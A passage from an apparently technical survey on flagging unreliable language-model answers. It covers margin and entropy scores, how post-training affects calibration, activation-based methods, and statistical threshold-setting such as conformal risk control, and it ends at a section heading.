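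An overall AUROC can hide this weakness. Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers have zero entropy and 70 of them are wrong, while 230 of the other 300 are wrong. Even if entropy only separated these two groups, its AUROC would be 0.83. But all 700 answers get the same score, so no threshold can bring the error rate among the remaining answers below 10% without withholding everything, and a team that needs 5% can't use this score.

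Phillips and colleagues found such a floor in practice. On trivia questions, the entropy over the meanings of sampled answers had AUROCs between 0.752 and 0.884 for four small models. But on a set of biomedical questions, filtering answers by entropy-based scores could not reduce the residual error of an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model to 15% at any useful coverage. When the researchers tuned a threshold on one sample to meet a strict error limit, the error rate on new questions stayed well above that limit. Combining the entropy score with a classifier trained on labelled answers and internal states lowered the floor.

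The margin is finer-grained than the entropy of a few samples, since one answer can have a margin of 0.97 and another 0.99. This helps only if confident right answers tend to have larger margins than confident wrong ones, which can be checked directly by plotting residual error against coverage, especially at low coverage. If residual error stops falling as the threshold rises, the remaining errors have margins as large as those of right answers.

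### Errors after a chain of reasoning

Most of these tests used top probability, entropy or agreement. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* measured the margin, at the option letter the model gives after writing out its reasoning. It reports 64 answers from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 198 graduate-level science questions.

The margins were usually large whether or not the answer was right. Even answers that contradicted the model's most frequent choice had a median logit margin of at least 20.4, or odds of hundreds of millions to one. The logit margin was above 10 for 82.0% of right answers and 76.2% of wrong ones. Flagging every answer below 10 would catch only 24% of the errors and also flag 18% of the right answers. About 72% of the flagged answers would be wrong, compared with 67% of all answers.

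Even this small difference appeared only between answers to different questions. Among answers to the same question, the right ones did not have detectably larger margins than the wrong ones.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, examined the same distinction in five newer reasoning models, including Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-20b and two Gemma 4 models. The models answered competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions many times. One of the scores was the logit gap between the most probable token and the twentieth most probable, which is different from the margin. The researchers averaged each score over all the tokens in a response.

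They then measured how well the average score for a question ranked questions by how often the model got them right, and how well the score ranked right responses above wrong ones to the same question. In both columns, 0.5 is chance:

| Score, averaged over the response | Between questions | Within a question |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap to the twentieth token | 0.740 | 0.615 |
| Entropy of the top 20 tokens | 0.664 | 0.532 |
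| Logarithm of the top probability | 0.659 | 0.528 |

An example from Zhou and colleagues shows how much the AUROC over all responses can differ from the AUROC within each question. A model answers one question ten times and is right nine times, and every response has a score of 1. It answers a second question ten times and is right once, and every response has a score of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 over all 20 responses but 0.5 within each question, because the scores within a question don't vary.

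Flagging normally involves one answer to each of many questions, so its success depends mainly on comparisons between questions. The logit gap ranked a right response to one question above a wrong response to another 80.1% of the time. The same score is a poor guide for choosing the best of several answers to one question. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) also found that the probability of a whole response often predicted correctness across the questions in a dataset but was not a good indicator among responses to the same prompt.

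Between-question results also depend on the mix of questions. When Zhou and colleagues kept only questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, the logit gap's score fell from 0.740 to 0.666. Questions the model always gets right are easy to tell apart from those it always gets wrong, so removing both makes the task harder. A flag can therefore perform better on a broad exam than on a set of uniformly difficult cases.

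The best tokens to score also differ between the two uses. For most of the models, the final answer's tokens were best for comparing responses to one question, with an average of 0.633. For comparing questions, the reasoning or the closing summary worked better, and the first 1,000 tokens were almost as informative as the full response. Scoring a fixed number of tokens also reduces the problem Mallappa found, where a confidence score mostly tracked the length of the reasoning.

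### How post-training alters calibration

Before a model becomes an assistant, it learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next, which is called cross-entropy loss. This loss rewards calibration. Suppose that answer A is right in 70% of cases that look alike to the model, and answer B in the rest. If the model gives A a probability of q, its average loss is

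−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The expected log loss is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.611. It rises to 0.935 at q = 0.95, because the loss is large in the 30% of cases where B is right.

Post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant, often uses a different objective. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model may receive a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it samples A with probability q, its average reward is

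0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

The expected reward keeps rising until q, the probability of answering A, reaches 1. Always answering A therefore gives the highest reward, even though A is right only 70% of the time. This kind of training pushes the model's probabilities towards overconfidence.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The first had no post-training. The second was trained to imitate example responses, which still uses cross-entropy loss. The third also went through direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. The first two were fairly well calibrated, but the third was clearly miscalibrated. Post-training therefore does not necessarily ruin calibration, and the loss it uses matters.

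Poor calibration can leave the ranking intact because AUROC depends only on order. Suppose post-training triples every logit margin on questions with two candidates:

| Logit margin before | Top probability before | Logit margin after | Top probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| 2.0 | 0.88 | 6.0 | 0.998 |

If the model was calibrated before, answers with a stated probability of 0.95 are now right only 73% of the time. But the answers still rank in the same order, so an engineer who withholds the same share of them will catch the same errors as before and only has to change the threshold.

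Training preserves the ranking of answers by margin only if it scales all the margins in a similar way. If it triples the margins on one kind of question and leaves those on another kind unchanged, an answer that had a margin of 1 can end up ranked above one that had a margin of 2. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, temperature scaling with one temperature per model removed most of the calibration error for Gemma 3 27B, which suggests that much of the distortion can be scaling that all the margins share.

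Plaut and colleagues' results are also consistent with this, since the chat models they tested were overconfident but still ranked errors well. But they did not test the same models before post-training, so their results can't show how much of the ranking post-training preserved.

### Calibration over meanings

On a multiple-choice question, one token can express the whole answer, so calibration of the next token is enough. The same free-text answer can be worded in many ways. A model might answer "Paris" with probability 0.4, "It's Paris" with 0.2 and "The capital is Paris" with 0.1. The meaning "Paris" then has a total probability of 0.7. A model is semantically calibrated if, among questions where the most probable meaning has a probability of 0.7, that meaning is right 70% of the time.

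Nothing in training refers to meanings, so it is not obvious why a model would have this property. Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation based on the cross-entropy loss. Suppose a model gives its most probable meaning 0.7 on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could lower the probability of every phrasing of that meaning by the same factor, until they add up to 0.6, and raise everything else in proportion. The relative probabilities of the phrasings stay the same, so the average loss changes only through the choice of meaning. It falls from

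−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696

to

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.673

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They then assume that large-scale training finds any such improvement that is easy to learn, which is plausible but has only partial theoretical support. The argument also requires that the evaluation questions resemble the training text.

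The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can estimate, from the question alone, how likely it is to end up with each meaning, because it generates text one token at a time and has to start shifting probability at the first token. This estimate is fairly easy when the question asks for the capital of France, but a model usually can't predict its answer to a long mathematics problem until it has worked through the steps. The theory therefore predicts good calibration for models without post-training that answer directly, but not for models that reason first or have gone through reinforcement learning.

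Results from more than 650 evaluations largely matched these predictions. The models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and answered trivia, factual and mathematics questions. Each model answered each question 50 times, and another model or a simple program grouped the answers by meaning. Nearly all the models without post-training, including very small ones, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

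Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the mechanism more directly. For each of several Qwen2.5 models, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's answers from the question alone. Models whose add-ons learned this better were better calibrated. The add-on needs no answer key, so an engineer could use it to predict where calibration is likely to fail.

Reasoning sometimes made models underconfident. On school mathematics problems, when models without post-training reasoned before answering, their most frequent answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples. An answer with 60% of the votes could be almost certain to be right. A vote-margin threshold chosen from answers given without reasoning would needlessly withhold many such answers.

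Semantic calibration in this sense concerns only the probability of the most probable meaning, not the semantic margin, which is its lead over the second most probable meaning. To test whether a larger margin makes an answer more likely to be right when the top probability is the same, researchers would need to group labelled answers by both top probability and margin.

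## What internal activations add to the margin

The margin reduces everything a model has computed about a question to one number. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also read its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Activations can help flag unreliable answers if they separate fragile answers from robust ones, or wrong answers from right ones, when the margins are the same.

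### The margin as a distance

Since each logit is the final internal state, h, multiplied by a row of the output matrix, w_i, plus a fixed bias, b_i, in some models, the logit margin is a linear function of h:

logit margin = (w_1 − w_2) · h + (b_1 − b_2)

If a perturbation moves h by a vector v, the margin changes by (w_1 − w_2) · v. The margin falls fastest when v points in the opposite direction to w_1 − w_2. It then falls by ‖w_1 − w_2‖, the length of the difference vector, for every unit that h moves. The shortest distance to a tie is

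distance = logit margin / ‖w_1 − w_2‖

Suppose two questions both have a logit margin of 2.0, but the difference vector has a length of 0.5 for the first and 2.0 for the second. Dividing the margin by the length gives the distance to the point where the answer changes, which is 4 for the first question and 1 for the second. A shift of 1.5 in the worst direction lowers the first margin to 1.25 and the second to −1.0, so only the second answer changes. With two candidates, the top probability is 0.88 for both questions, so any score based only on the probabilities is the same for both.

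A lower-ranked candidate can be nearer than the runner-up. If the runner-up trails by 2.0 with a length of 0.5, its distance is 2.0 / 0.5 = 4. A third candidate that trails by 3.0 with a length of 2.0 is only 1.5 away. The distance to the nearest change of answer is therefore the smallest distance among all candidates other than the top one.

Dividing by the length can change the ranking of answers only if the lengths differ. On yes-or-no questions, the difference vector always has the same length, so distance and logit margin rank answers identically. A four-option exam has six pairs of letters and so at most six lengths, which an engineer can compute from the weights before running any questions. If they are similar, the distance adds almost nothing. It can change the ranking more on free text, where any two tokens can be the top candidates.

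The distance is also measured in the worst possible direction. The final state of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so a random shift typically has only 1/√4,096, or 1/64, of its length along any given direction. It would have to be about 64 times as long as the worst-case shift to have the same typical effect on the margin. Real shifts are neither random nor worst-case, so the distance alone doesn't give the chance of a flip.

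### The Token Constraint Bound

*Beyond Confidence* uses the same geometry to measure how far h can move before the whole probability distribution changes noticeably. Let μ be the average of all the output vectors, each weighted by its token's probability. The Token Constraint Bound is

δ = ε / √( p_1²‖w_1 − μ‖² + p_2²‖w_2 − μ‖² + … )

The sum covers the whole vocabulary, and the user chooses the tolerance ε. To a first approximation, if h moves by no more than δ, the probabilities change by at most ε in Euclidean norm.

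The bound differs from the distance to a flip. For two candidates whose output vectors are L apart, the formula simplifies to ε / (√2 × p_1 × p_2 × L). At an exact tie, the bound is about 2.83ε/L, even though the distance to a flip is zero.

Spreading the probability over more tokens can increase the bound. Suppose every output vector lies at the same distance r from μ. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 each give a bound of 1.41ε/r, while a hundred tokens with probabilities of 0.01 each give 10ε/r. In the second case, no single probability changes much, but the top answer could easily change.

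Tests on Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. Across 309 varied prompts, the bound correlated at 0.95 with a measure of how widely the model spread its probability, and at −0.40 with the logit margin. The bound rose with the margin only on 360 prompts chosen for high confidence, where the correlation was 0.62. Flagging every answer with a low bound would therefore miss many answers that the model barely preferred to others.

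The bound can also be high for wrong answers. On one school mathematics problem, adding a clarifying "7 days" to the question reduced accuracy from 100% to 0% and raised the bound from 8.2 to 47.0. The logit margin also rose, from 3.25 to 5.23, so neither score revealed the drop in accuracy.

The bound may be more useful for choosing prompts. When the researchers chose prompts for both accuracy and a high bound, worst-case accuracy under perturbation was 65%, compared with 40% for prompts chosen by the probability of the right answer. They did not compare this with choosing prompts by margin.

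### Pushing the state until the answer changes

Perturbing a question changes a model's activations from the early layers onward, so measuring robustness only at the last layer gives an incomplete result. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (Komanduri, Afshar et al., 2026) defines the causal robustness margin as the smallest internal intervention that changes the meaning of the answer.

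The researchers estimate it by pushing the activations in one direction. A tool called the Jacobian lens converts the state at an intermediate layer into the words the model is likely to produce later. For each question, they find the word that ranks first most often across the last ten layers. They then add that word's vector to the states in these layers or subtract it, increasing the strength from 0.01 to 0.50 of the state's length until the answer changes. This can take up to 100 extra runs per question, and a smaller push in another direction might also change the answer.

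Wrong answers had smaller causal robustness margins on average in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors:

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.743 | 0.751 | 0.711 |
| PopQA (facts about named entities) | 0.670 | 0.736 | 0.697 |
| SciQ (school science) | 0.693 | 0.666 | 0.654 |
| MedQA (medical licensing exams) | 0.706 | 0.624 | 0.558 |
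| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.579 | 0.577 | 0.573 |

The top token probability, which needs no intervention, had a higher AUROC in 11 of the 15 combinations. Komanduri and colleagues also fitted a simple classifier to both scores, which raised the AUROC by about 0.02 on average over the top token probability alone. The gains were largest on TruthfulQA, where the probability alone was close to chance.

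On MedQA, the only multiple-choice set and the only medical one, the combination did worse than the probability alone for all three models. The AUROC fell from 0.755 to 0.730 for Llama, from 0.656 to 0.653 for Qwen and from 0.617 to 0.589 for Gemma. Adding the causal robustness margin to entropy also lowered the AUROC on MedQA.

To test whether the causal robustness margin responds to knowledge, Komanduri and colleagues trained the models on Wikipedia facts. The average margin rose from 0.040 to 0.072 for questions that Llama answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards, and fell slightly for questions it still got wrong. In Qwen, the average rose almost as much for entities left out of the training (by 0.016) as for those included (by 0.018), so part of the increase did not come from learning the facts.

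### Confidence from perturbed final states

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, use an intervention that takes less compute. Their method, CCPS, changes only the final state, so each step repeats the multiplication by the output matrix without rerunning the model.

For each answer token, CCPS finds the direction of change in the model's hidden state that lowers the token's probability fastest. It moves the state in that direction in five steps and records 75 features, including the original margin, the margins after the steps and how far the state must move to change the top token. A small neural network, trained on answers marked right or wrong, turns these features into a probability that the answer is right.

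The fastest direction is μ − w_1. With two candidates, this is opposite to w_1 − w_2, so the push needed to change the answer equals the geometric distance. With more candidates, the direction depends on all the rivals and may not be the shortest route to any of them. All 75 features come from the original final state and the weights, so CCPS collects no new information about the question, but it may summarise the state better than the margin does.

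The researchers trained the network on a mixture of other question sets and tested it on four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice MMLU questions, CCPS had an AUROC for correctness of 0.771 to 0.833, compared with 0.653 to 0.782 for LitCab, a method that trains an extra layer to adjust the logits. On the harder MMLU-Pro, CCPS scored 0.679 to 0.778 and LitCab 0.601 to 0.703. CCPS was also well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.042 to 0.065 on the two sets. When the models answered MMLU questions in free text, a method that fine-tunes the model to judge its own answers had a higher AUROC than CCPS for two of the four models.

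The comparison doesn't test the original answer's margin on its own, although it is one of the 75 features CCPS uses, so the results don't show how much CCPS improves on the margin. An engineer can find out by training the same classifier once with only the original margin and once with all the features.

### Rewritten exam questions

*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* directly compares activations with the margin for predicting flips. The researchers rewrote 500 MMLU questions in six published ways, including changing the sentence structure and adding red herrings. They counted a change from a right answer to a wrong one as a failure.

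Their compact score combines three numbers: the logit margin on the original question, the displacement and the growth. The displacement is the distance between the internal states for the original and rewritten questions at a late layer. The growth is how many times larger this distance is a few layers later. In Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, the researchers measured the displacement at layer 52 and its growth up to layer 54. After putting the three numbers on a common scale, they fitted

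log-odds of failure = c_0 − c_1 × margin + c_2 × displacement + c_3 × growth

where c_1, c_2 and c_3 are positive. For each test, they left out both the questions and the kind of rewrite being tested when they fitted the score.

| Model | Questions first answered correctly | Rewrites | Failures | AUROC, margin alone | AUROC, compact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 399 | 2,394 | 193 (8.1%) | 0.869 | 0.953 |
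| Gemma 4 31B | 428 | 2,568 | 185 (7.2%) | 0.787 | 0.910 |

The activation measures can distinguish between rewrites of the same question, which the original margin can't. For 92 questions, some rewrites made Qwen fail and others didn't. When a failed rewrite was paired with a successful one, the failed rewrite had the larger displacement 68.0% of the time and the larger growth 77.8% of the time. A sum of the two was larger for the failed rewrite 81.4% of the time.

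The layers between the displacement and the output also matter, because they can amplify, shrink or redirect the displacement. The researchers first tried to apply the geometric reading halfway through Qwen, at layer 32, by estimating how much each displacement would reduce the margin if the rest of the network were linear. This estimate had an AUROC of 0.683, well below that of the margin alone, and it almost never predicted the changes in answers that did occur.

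An intervention on 44 questions confirmed that direction matters. For each question, the researchers took a failed rewrite and changed the direction of the sideways part of its displacement, using a successful rewrite of the same question as the guide and keeping the displacement's size and growth the same. This corrected 33 of the 44 answers (75%), compared with about 39% for random directions. Two rewrites with the same compact score can therefore have different effects.

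The AUROC of 0.953 is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the two layers using the same MMLU questions. Some of the rewrites may also have changed the right answer. An AI system checked 600 of them by a strict standard and accepted only 261 as keeping the task the same. The score did about as well on the accepted rewrites as on the rest, but these overlapped with the data used to fit it.

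On new rewrites of questions from ReClor, a test of logical reasoning, the margin alone predicted Qwen's failures better than the compact score did, with an AUROC of 0.956 compared with 0.926. A version of the compact score that replaced the growth with the displacement at layer 54 reached 0.978, but the researchers developed it after seeing the first result. These differences are uncertain because only 15 of the 604 rewrites produced failures. The compact score also predicted an average failure rate of 10.0%, four times the actual rate of 2.5%.

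A more basic problem with using the compact score as a flag is that it requires running Qwen on the rewritten question up to layer 54. Running the last ten layers as well would show whether the answer changed.

The score also requires the original answer to be right, which a deployed system can't verify, so it is better suited to finding weaknesses before deployment. A search over 241 new questions used the score to select rewrites without looking at the model's answers to them. Of the selected rewrites, 20.0% made the model fail, compared with 2.5% of those the score rated low-risk.

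### Where flipped answers diverge

The logit lens shows how early the effect of a perturbation appears. It multiplies the state at each layer by the output matrix, as if that layer were the last, and reads off the most probable token. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) applied it to 677 school mathematics problems and a variant of each, with the names changed or the numbers written differently, such as "5 dollars" for "$5".

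The changes turned a right answer into a wrong one for 28.8% to 45.1% of problems, depending on the model. The researchers recorded the first layer at which the original problem and its variant had different top tokens:

| Model | Layers | First difference, flipped answers | First difference, other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 9.1 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 13.0 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 17.2 | 19.5 |

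Flipped answers diverged about two layers earlier on average than unflipped ones, but the two groups overlapped too much for the layer of divergence to be a good flag. The first differing layer predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.579 for Mistral, 0.540 for Llama and 0.605 for Qwen. The share of later layers in which the difference kept growing had AUROCs of 0.679, 0.593 and 0.560, respectively. Computing either score requires the perturbed problem, and Han and colleagues did not compare either with the margin.

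The models also differed in where the failures could be repaired. Han and colleagues took 60 flipped answers from each model and copied states from the original run into the perturbed one, one layer at a time. This restored the right answer in 43 cases for Llama, 3 for Mistral and none for Qwen. A flag based on a particular layer in one model may therefore have to be redesigned for another.

### Detecting a bad input and predicting a wrong answer

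Activations can clearly signal a problem without predicting whether the answer is wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave four small models multi-step arithmetic problems and secretly inserted a mistake into an earlier step. They also tested one of the models in a mode that reasons at length before answering. To detect the mistake, they used a probe, a simple linear classifier trained on the activations.

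The probe detected the mistake almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.985. It also detected kinds of mistake that were missing from its training data, with AUROCs above 0.91. But it could not predict which mistakes would make the final answer wrong, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than chance.

Goel and colleagues also computed six signals from the output probabilities, including the gap between the top two tokens, averaged over the response. On the two Llama models, this gap was worse than chance at detecting the mistake but slightly better than the probe at predicting a wrong final answer, with AUROCs of 0.585 and 0.621. For the Qwen model that reasoned at length, it was at chance.

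The researchers trained the probe to detect mistakes in the input, so this test doesn't measure everything that activations could reveal. A probe trained on right and wrong final answers might have done better. The models also answered at most 31% of the unaltered problems correctly, so the inserted mistakes could turn few right answers into wrong ones. Still, the result matters to anyone building a monitor from a probe, because it shows that a high AUROC for detecting bad inputs does not imply a high AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

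### When access to the weights is worth having

Activations add too little to the prediction of flips to justify choosing a model because it gives access to them. The clearest improvement over the margin requires running the model on the perturbed question, and comparing the two answers is then simpler and more reliable than using activations.

Internal activations are more promising for detecting confident errors, where Wang's activation-based classifiers did better than output scores. A team that already runs an open-weight model can save the final state during the original run, so trying such a classifier takes little extra work beyond labelling some answers. The classifier is worth keeping if it gives lower residual error than the margin alone on new questions, at the coverage the team plans to use.

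A team that uses a commercial model would have to switch to an open one to read activations. Suppose the commercial model gets 10 of 100 answers wrong, and a margin flag withholds 20 answers, including 5 of the wrong ones. That leaves 5 errors in 80 answers, or 6.25%. If the open model gets 16 answers wrong, a flag that withholds 20 answers has to catch 11 of the errors (69%) to match that rate, whereas the margin flag caught half. None of the AUROC gains measured so far shows that activations can make up such a difference.

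## Setting a threshold and stating what it guarantees

The right threshold for flagging an answer depends on how serious the mistakes would be. A larger number of labelled examples supports a stronger guarantee about that threshold.

### The procedure

The engineer first names the event that the flag should prevent, such as a wrong answer, an answer that changes when the prompt is reworded, or a disagreement with a more expensive model. The engineer then collects examples labelled for that event.

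The labelled examples should come from the intended use, with the same model version, prompt and answer format. They should also be independent. Answers to ten questions about one patient's file tend to be right or wrong together, so they carry less information than answers to ten questions about different patients.

In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) used 500 labelled examples to set thresholds meant to catch a given share of a model's errors, then measured the share caught on 1,000 new questions. When both samples were trivia questions, the share caught differed from the intended share by less than 5 percentage points on average for 17 of 19 uncertainty scores for Llama 3 8B. For GPT-4o mini, the difference was 5 to 8 points for most scores. When thresholds set on mathematics problems were applied to trivia, the difference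 was as much as 29.5 points.

Once the answers are labeled, the engineer sorts them by margin and calculates coverage and residual error at each possible threshold. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 answers. The last two columns show the result of placing the threshold at the bottom of each band.

| Logit margin | Answers | Wrong | Error rate in band | Coverage | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
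| 0 to 1 | 150 | 60 | 40% | 100% | 14.1% |
| 1 to 2 | 150 | 36 | 24% | 85% | 9.5% |
| 2 to 4 | 200 | 24 | 12% | 70% | 6.4% |
| 4 to 6 | 200 | 12 | 6% | 50% | 4.2% |
| Above 6 | 300 | 9 | 3% | 30% | 3.0% |

Plotting residual error against coverage shows how many more answers the system must withhold to reduce errors further. The engineer picks a point on this curve, fixes the threshold, and tests it on fresh examples, because a threshold that looks best on one sample often does so partly by luck.

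### The cost rule

Suppose that a review costs r and always gives the right answer, and that an accepted wrong answer costs w. Flagging an answer then costs r. Accepting an answer with a probability of error e costs e × w on average. Flagging is cheaper when e × w is greater than r, or

e > r/w

Chow's rule for rejecting printed characters has the same form, with t in place of r/w.

If a review costs £6 and a wrong answer £60, the system should flag every answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. In the table, this means flagging the bands with error rates of 40%, 24% and 12%, so the threshold is 4. The 500 reviews cost £3,000 and the 21 remaining errors cost £1,260, a total of £4,260. A threshold of 2 would cost £4,500 and a threshold of 6 would cost £4,740.

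The 10% applies to each answer separately. A team that treated it as a target for residual error could lower the threshold to 1, where residual error is 9.5% because the safer answers pull the average down. It would then accept 150 answers with a 24% error rate, and its total cost would rise to £5,760.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they are wrong in a fraction v of cases, a review costs r + v × w on average, and the rule becomes e > r/w + v. The cost of an error can also depend on the answer. Wrongly telling a patient that two drugs are safe together may do far more harm than wrongly warning against the combination, so the two answers need different thresholds.

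### From a margin to a probability of error

The cost rule needs a probability of error, but the same margin can correspond to different probabilities. With two candidates, a logit margin of 2 means a 12% chance of error if the model is calibrated, but a 30% chance at Gemma 3 27B's fitted temperature. If r/w is 20%, the system should accept the answer at a 12% chance of error and flag it at 30%.

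Temperature scaling estimates the probability of error by fitting one temperature, T, to labelled questions. It picks the T that minimises the average of −ln(probability of the right option). The estimated probability of error is 1 minus the top probability after dividing the logits by T. For the four logits used at the start (2.219, 2.104, 0.470 and 0), a T of 2 lowers the top probability from 0.46 to 0.37, so the estimated chance of error rises from 54% to 63%.

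With more than two options, this estimate depends on all the logits, so the cost rule becomes a threshold on the rescaled top probability. An engineer who wants a threshold on the margin itself can use logistic regression, which fits two numbers, a and b:

log-odds of error = a − b × logit margin

Provided that b is positive, a larger margin always means a lower estimated risk. Setting the probability of error to r/w and solving for the margin gives the threshold:

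threshold = [a + ln((w − r)/r)] / b

Suppose the fit gives a = −0.4 and b = 0.5. With the costs above, ln(54/6) is 2.197, so the threshold is (−0.4 + 2.197)/0.5, or about 3.6. With two candidates, temperature scaling is the special case where a = 0 and b = 1/T.

Temperature scaling requires knowing the correct option for every question, while logistic regression requires knowing only whether each answer was right or wrong. Logistic regression also works for flips, with "flipped" and "unchanged" as the labels.

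Confident errors can make both maps underestimate the error rate at large margins. The logistic curve above gives an error probability of 3.2% at a margin of 6 and 0.45% at a margin of 10, but if a model has firmly learned some false facts, its real error rate may level off at 3%. Comparing estimated and observed error rates within bands of margin, especially the highest, reveals this problem.

### How many examples a bound needs

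A small sample can make a poor threshold look safe. Suppose the engineer fixes a threshold in advance, checks n accepted answers and finds no errors. If the true residual error were u, the probability of this result would be (1 − u)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of u at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − u)^n = 0.05

If n checked answers contain no errors, the bound on the error rate is below 5% when 0.95^n is below 0.05. This takes 59 answers, since 0.95^58 is 0.051 and 0.95^59 is 0.048. With one error it takes 93 answers, with two 124, and with three 153. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound generalizes this to any number of errors. It is the error rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of finding so few errors.

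These numbers include only accepted answers. At 50% coverage, the engineer would need about 118 questions to get 59 accepted answers, but can save labelling time by running the flag first and labelling only the answers it accepts.

Good thresholds can also fail such a small test. If the true residual error is 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 59 answers is 55%, and if it is 3%, the chance is only 17%. In the invented table, even the threshold of 6 falls short of a 5% guarantee, because its 9 errors in 300 accepted answers give an observed rate of 3.0% but an upper bound of about 5.2%.

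Plaut and colleagues got useful thresholds from 20 labelled questions, but they chose those thresholds to maximise a score. Guaranteeing a maximum error rate takes far more data.

### Trying several thresholds

A 95% bound has a 5% chance of being too low. If an engineer tests 20 unrelated flags that each have a true residual error of exactly 5%, the chance that at least one appears to pass can reach 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The chance is smaller for thresholds tested on the same answers, because they overlap, but picking whichever one passes still invalidates the 95% claim.

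The engineer can solve this by choosing a threshold on one half of the data and calculating the bound on the other, where 59 accepted answers without an error are again enough. Alternatively, the engineer can divide the permitted 5% chance of a false pass by the number of thresholds tried, which is called a Bonferroni correction. With 50 thresholds, each one gets a 0.1% chance, and the number of error-free answers needed rises from 59 to 135.

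*Learn then Test* (2021) sets out a general method for choosing a threshold with a statistical guarantee. When applied to a flag for unreliable answers, the method calculates an exact binomial upper bound on the error rate among accepted answers at each candidate threshold and corrects for the number of candidates. The result is a statement such as "with 90% confidence, the error rate among answers accepted at this threshold is at most 5%".

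Researchers can easily correct for some choices and forget others. Salem and colleagues set separate thresholds for groups of questions and divided the permitted risk by the number of groups. But they also searched 100 candidate thresholds within each group without dividing the risk among them, so their stated confidence is probably too high. Small groups also make the error limit hard to meet. Salem and colleagues excluded groups with fewer than 30 labelled examples, but even 30 accepted answers without an error give a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the error rate, barely below their 10% limit.

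### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) handles the choice of threshold differently. Each answer has a loss, which here is 1 if the system accepts the answer and it is wrong, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that k of n labelled answers are accepted errors at a given threshold. The method picks the lowest threshold at which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the target. The extra 1 counts the next, unlabelled answer as an accepted error in advance.

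With a target of 5%, a threshold of 1 fails in the invented table, because 82/1,001 is 8.2%. A threshold of 2 passes, because 46/1,001 is 4.6%.

The method needs no separate correction for trying several thresholds. There is a lowest threshold at which at most 5% of all 1,001 answers, including the new one, are accepted errors. If the new answer is equally likely to be any of the 1,001, its chance of being an accepted error at that threshold is at most 5%. The method never picks a lower threshold than this, because it counts the new answer as an accepted error in advance. Raising the threshold can only flag more answers, so the chance stays at or below 5%.

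This argument assumes that the old and new answers are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. That assumption can fail when the flag is used in a new domain. The guarantee is also an average over both the labelled sample and the new example, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, so some samples will produce a threshold whose error rate exceeds the target.

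This guarantee, like the one Kalita and Singh tested for flips, limits a share of all answers, not the residual error, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. At the threshold of 2, accepted errors make up 4.5% of all 1,000 answers but 6.4% of the 700 accepted ones. The original theorem doesn't cover residual error because residual error can rise when the threshold rises. For example, if 5 of 100 accepted answers are wrong and a higher threshold removes 10 right ones, residual error goes from 5% to 5.6%.

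*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to this case. An accepted right answer has a loss of 0, an accepted wrong answer 1, and a flagged answer α. The average loss is at most α exactly when residual error is at most α. Raising the threshold increases the loss on any right answer it newly flags, so the earlier argument no longer works.

The replacement guarantee depends on stability. The measure of stability, β, is roughly how much higher the loss is on examples left out when choosing the threshold than on examples included. Aiming for α − β instead of α restores the guarantee. β is small if residual error crosses the target once and keeps falling, because leaving out one example then hardly moves the threshold. If the error stays near the target over a wide range of thresholds, leaving out one example can move the threshold a long way.

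On ImageNet photographs, with 1,000 labelled examples and a target accuracy of 90%, Angelopoulos estimated β at 0.006. Accuracy among accepted predictions was just below 90% without the correction and slightly above it with the correction. Learn then Test accepted fewer predictions because its guarantee is stricter. The estimate of β comes from resampling the labelled data and has not yet been proved to be always reliable.

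Without such evidence of stability, the guarantee is much weaker. Angelopoulos's bound for almost any loss allows an excess of about 7.5 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 101 candidate thresholds. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) likewise finds that the excess grows with the logarithm of the number of thresholds and shrinks as the sample grows. It also proves that removing this excess generally requires further assumptions.

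### A clinical routing study

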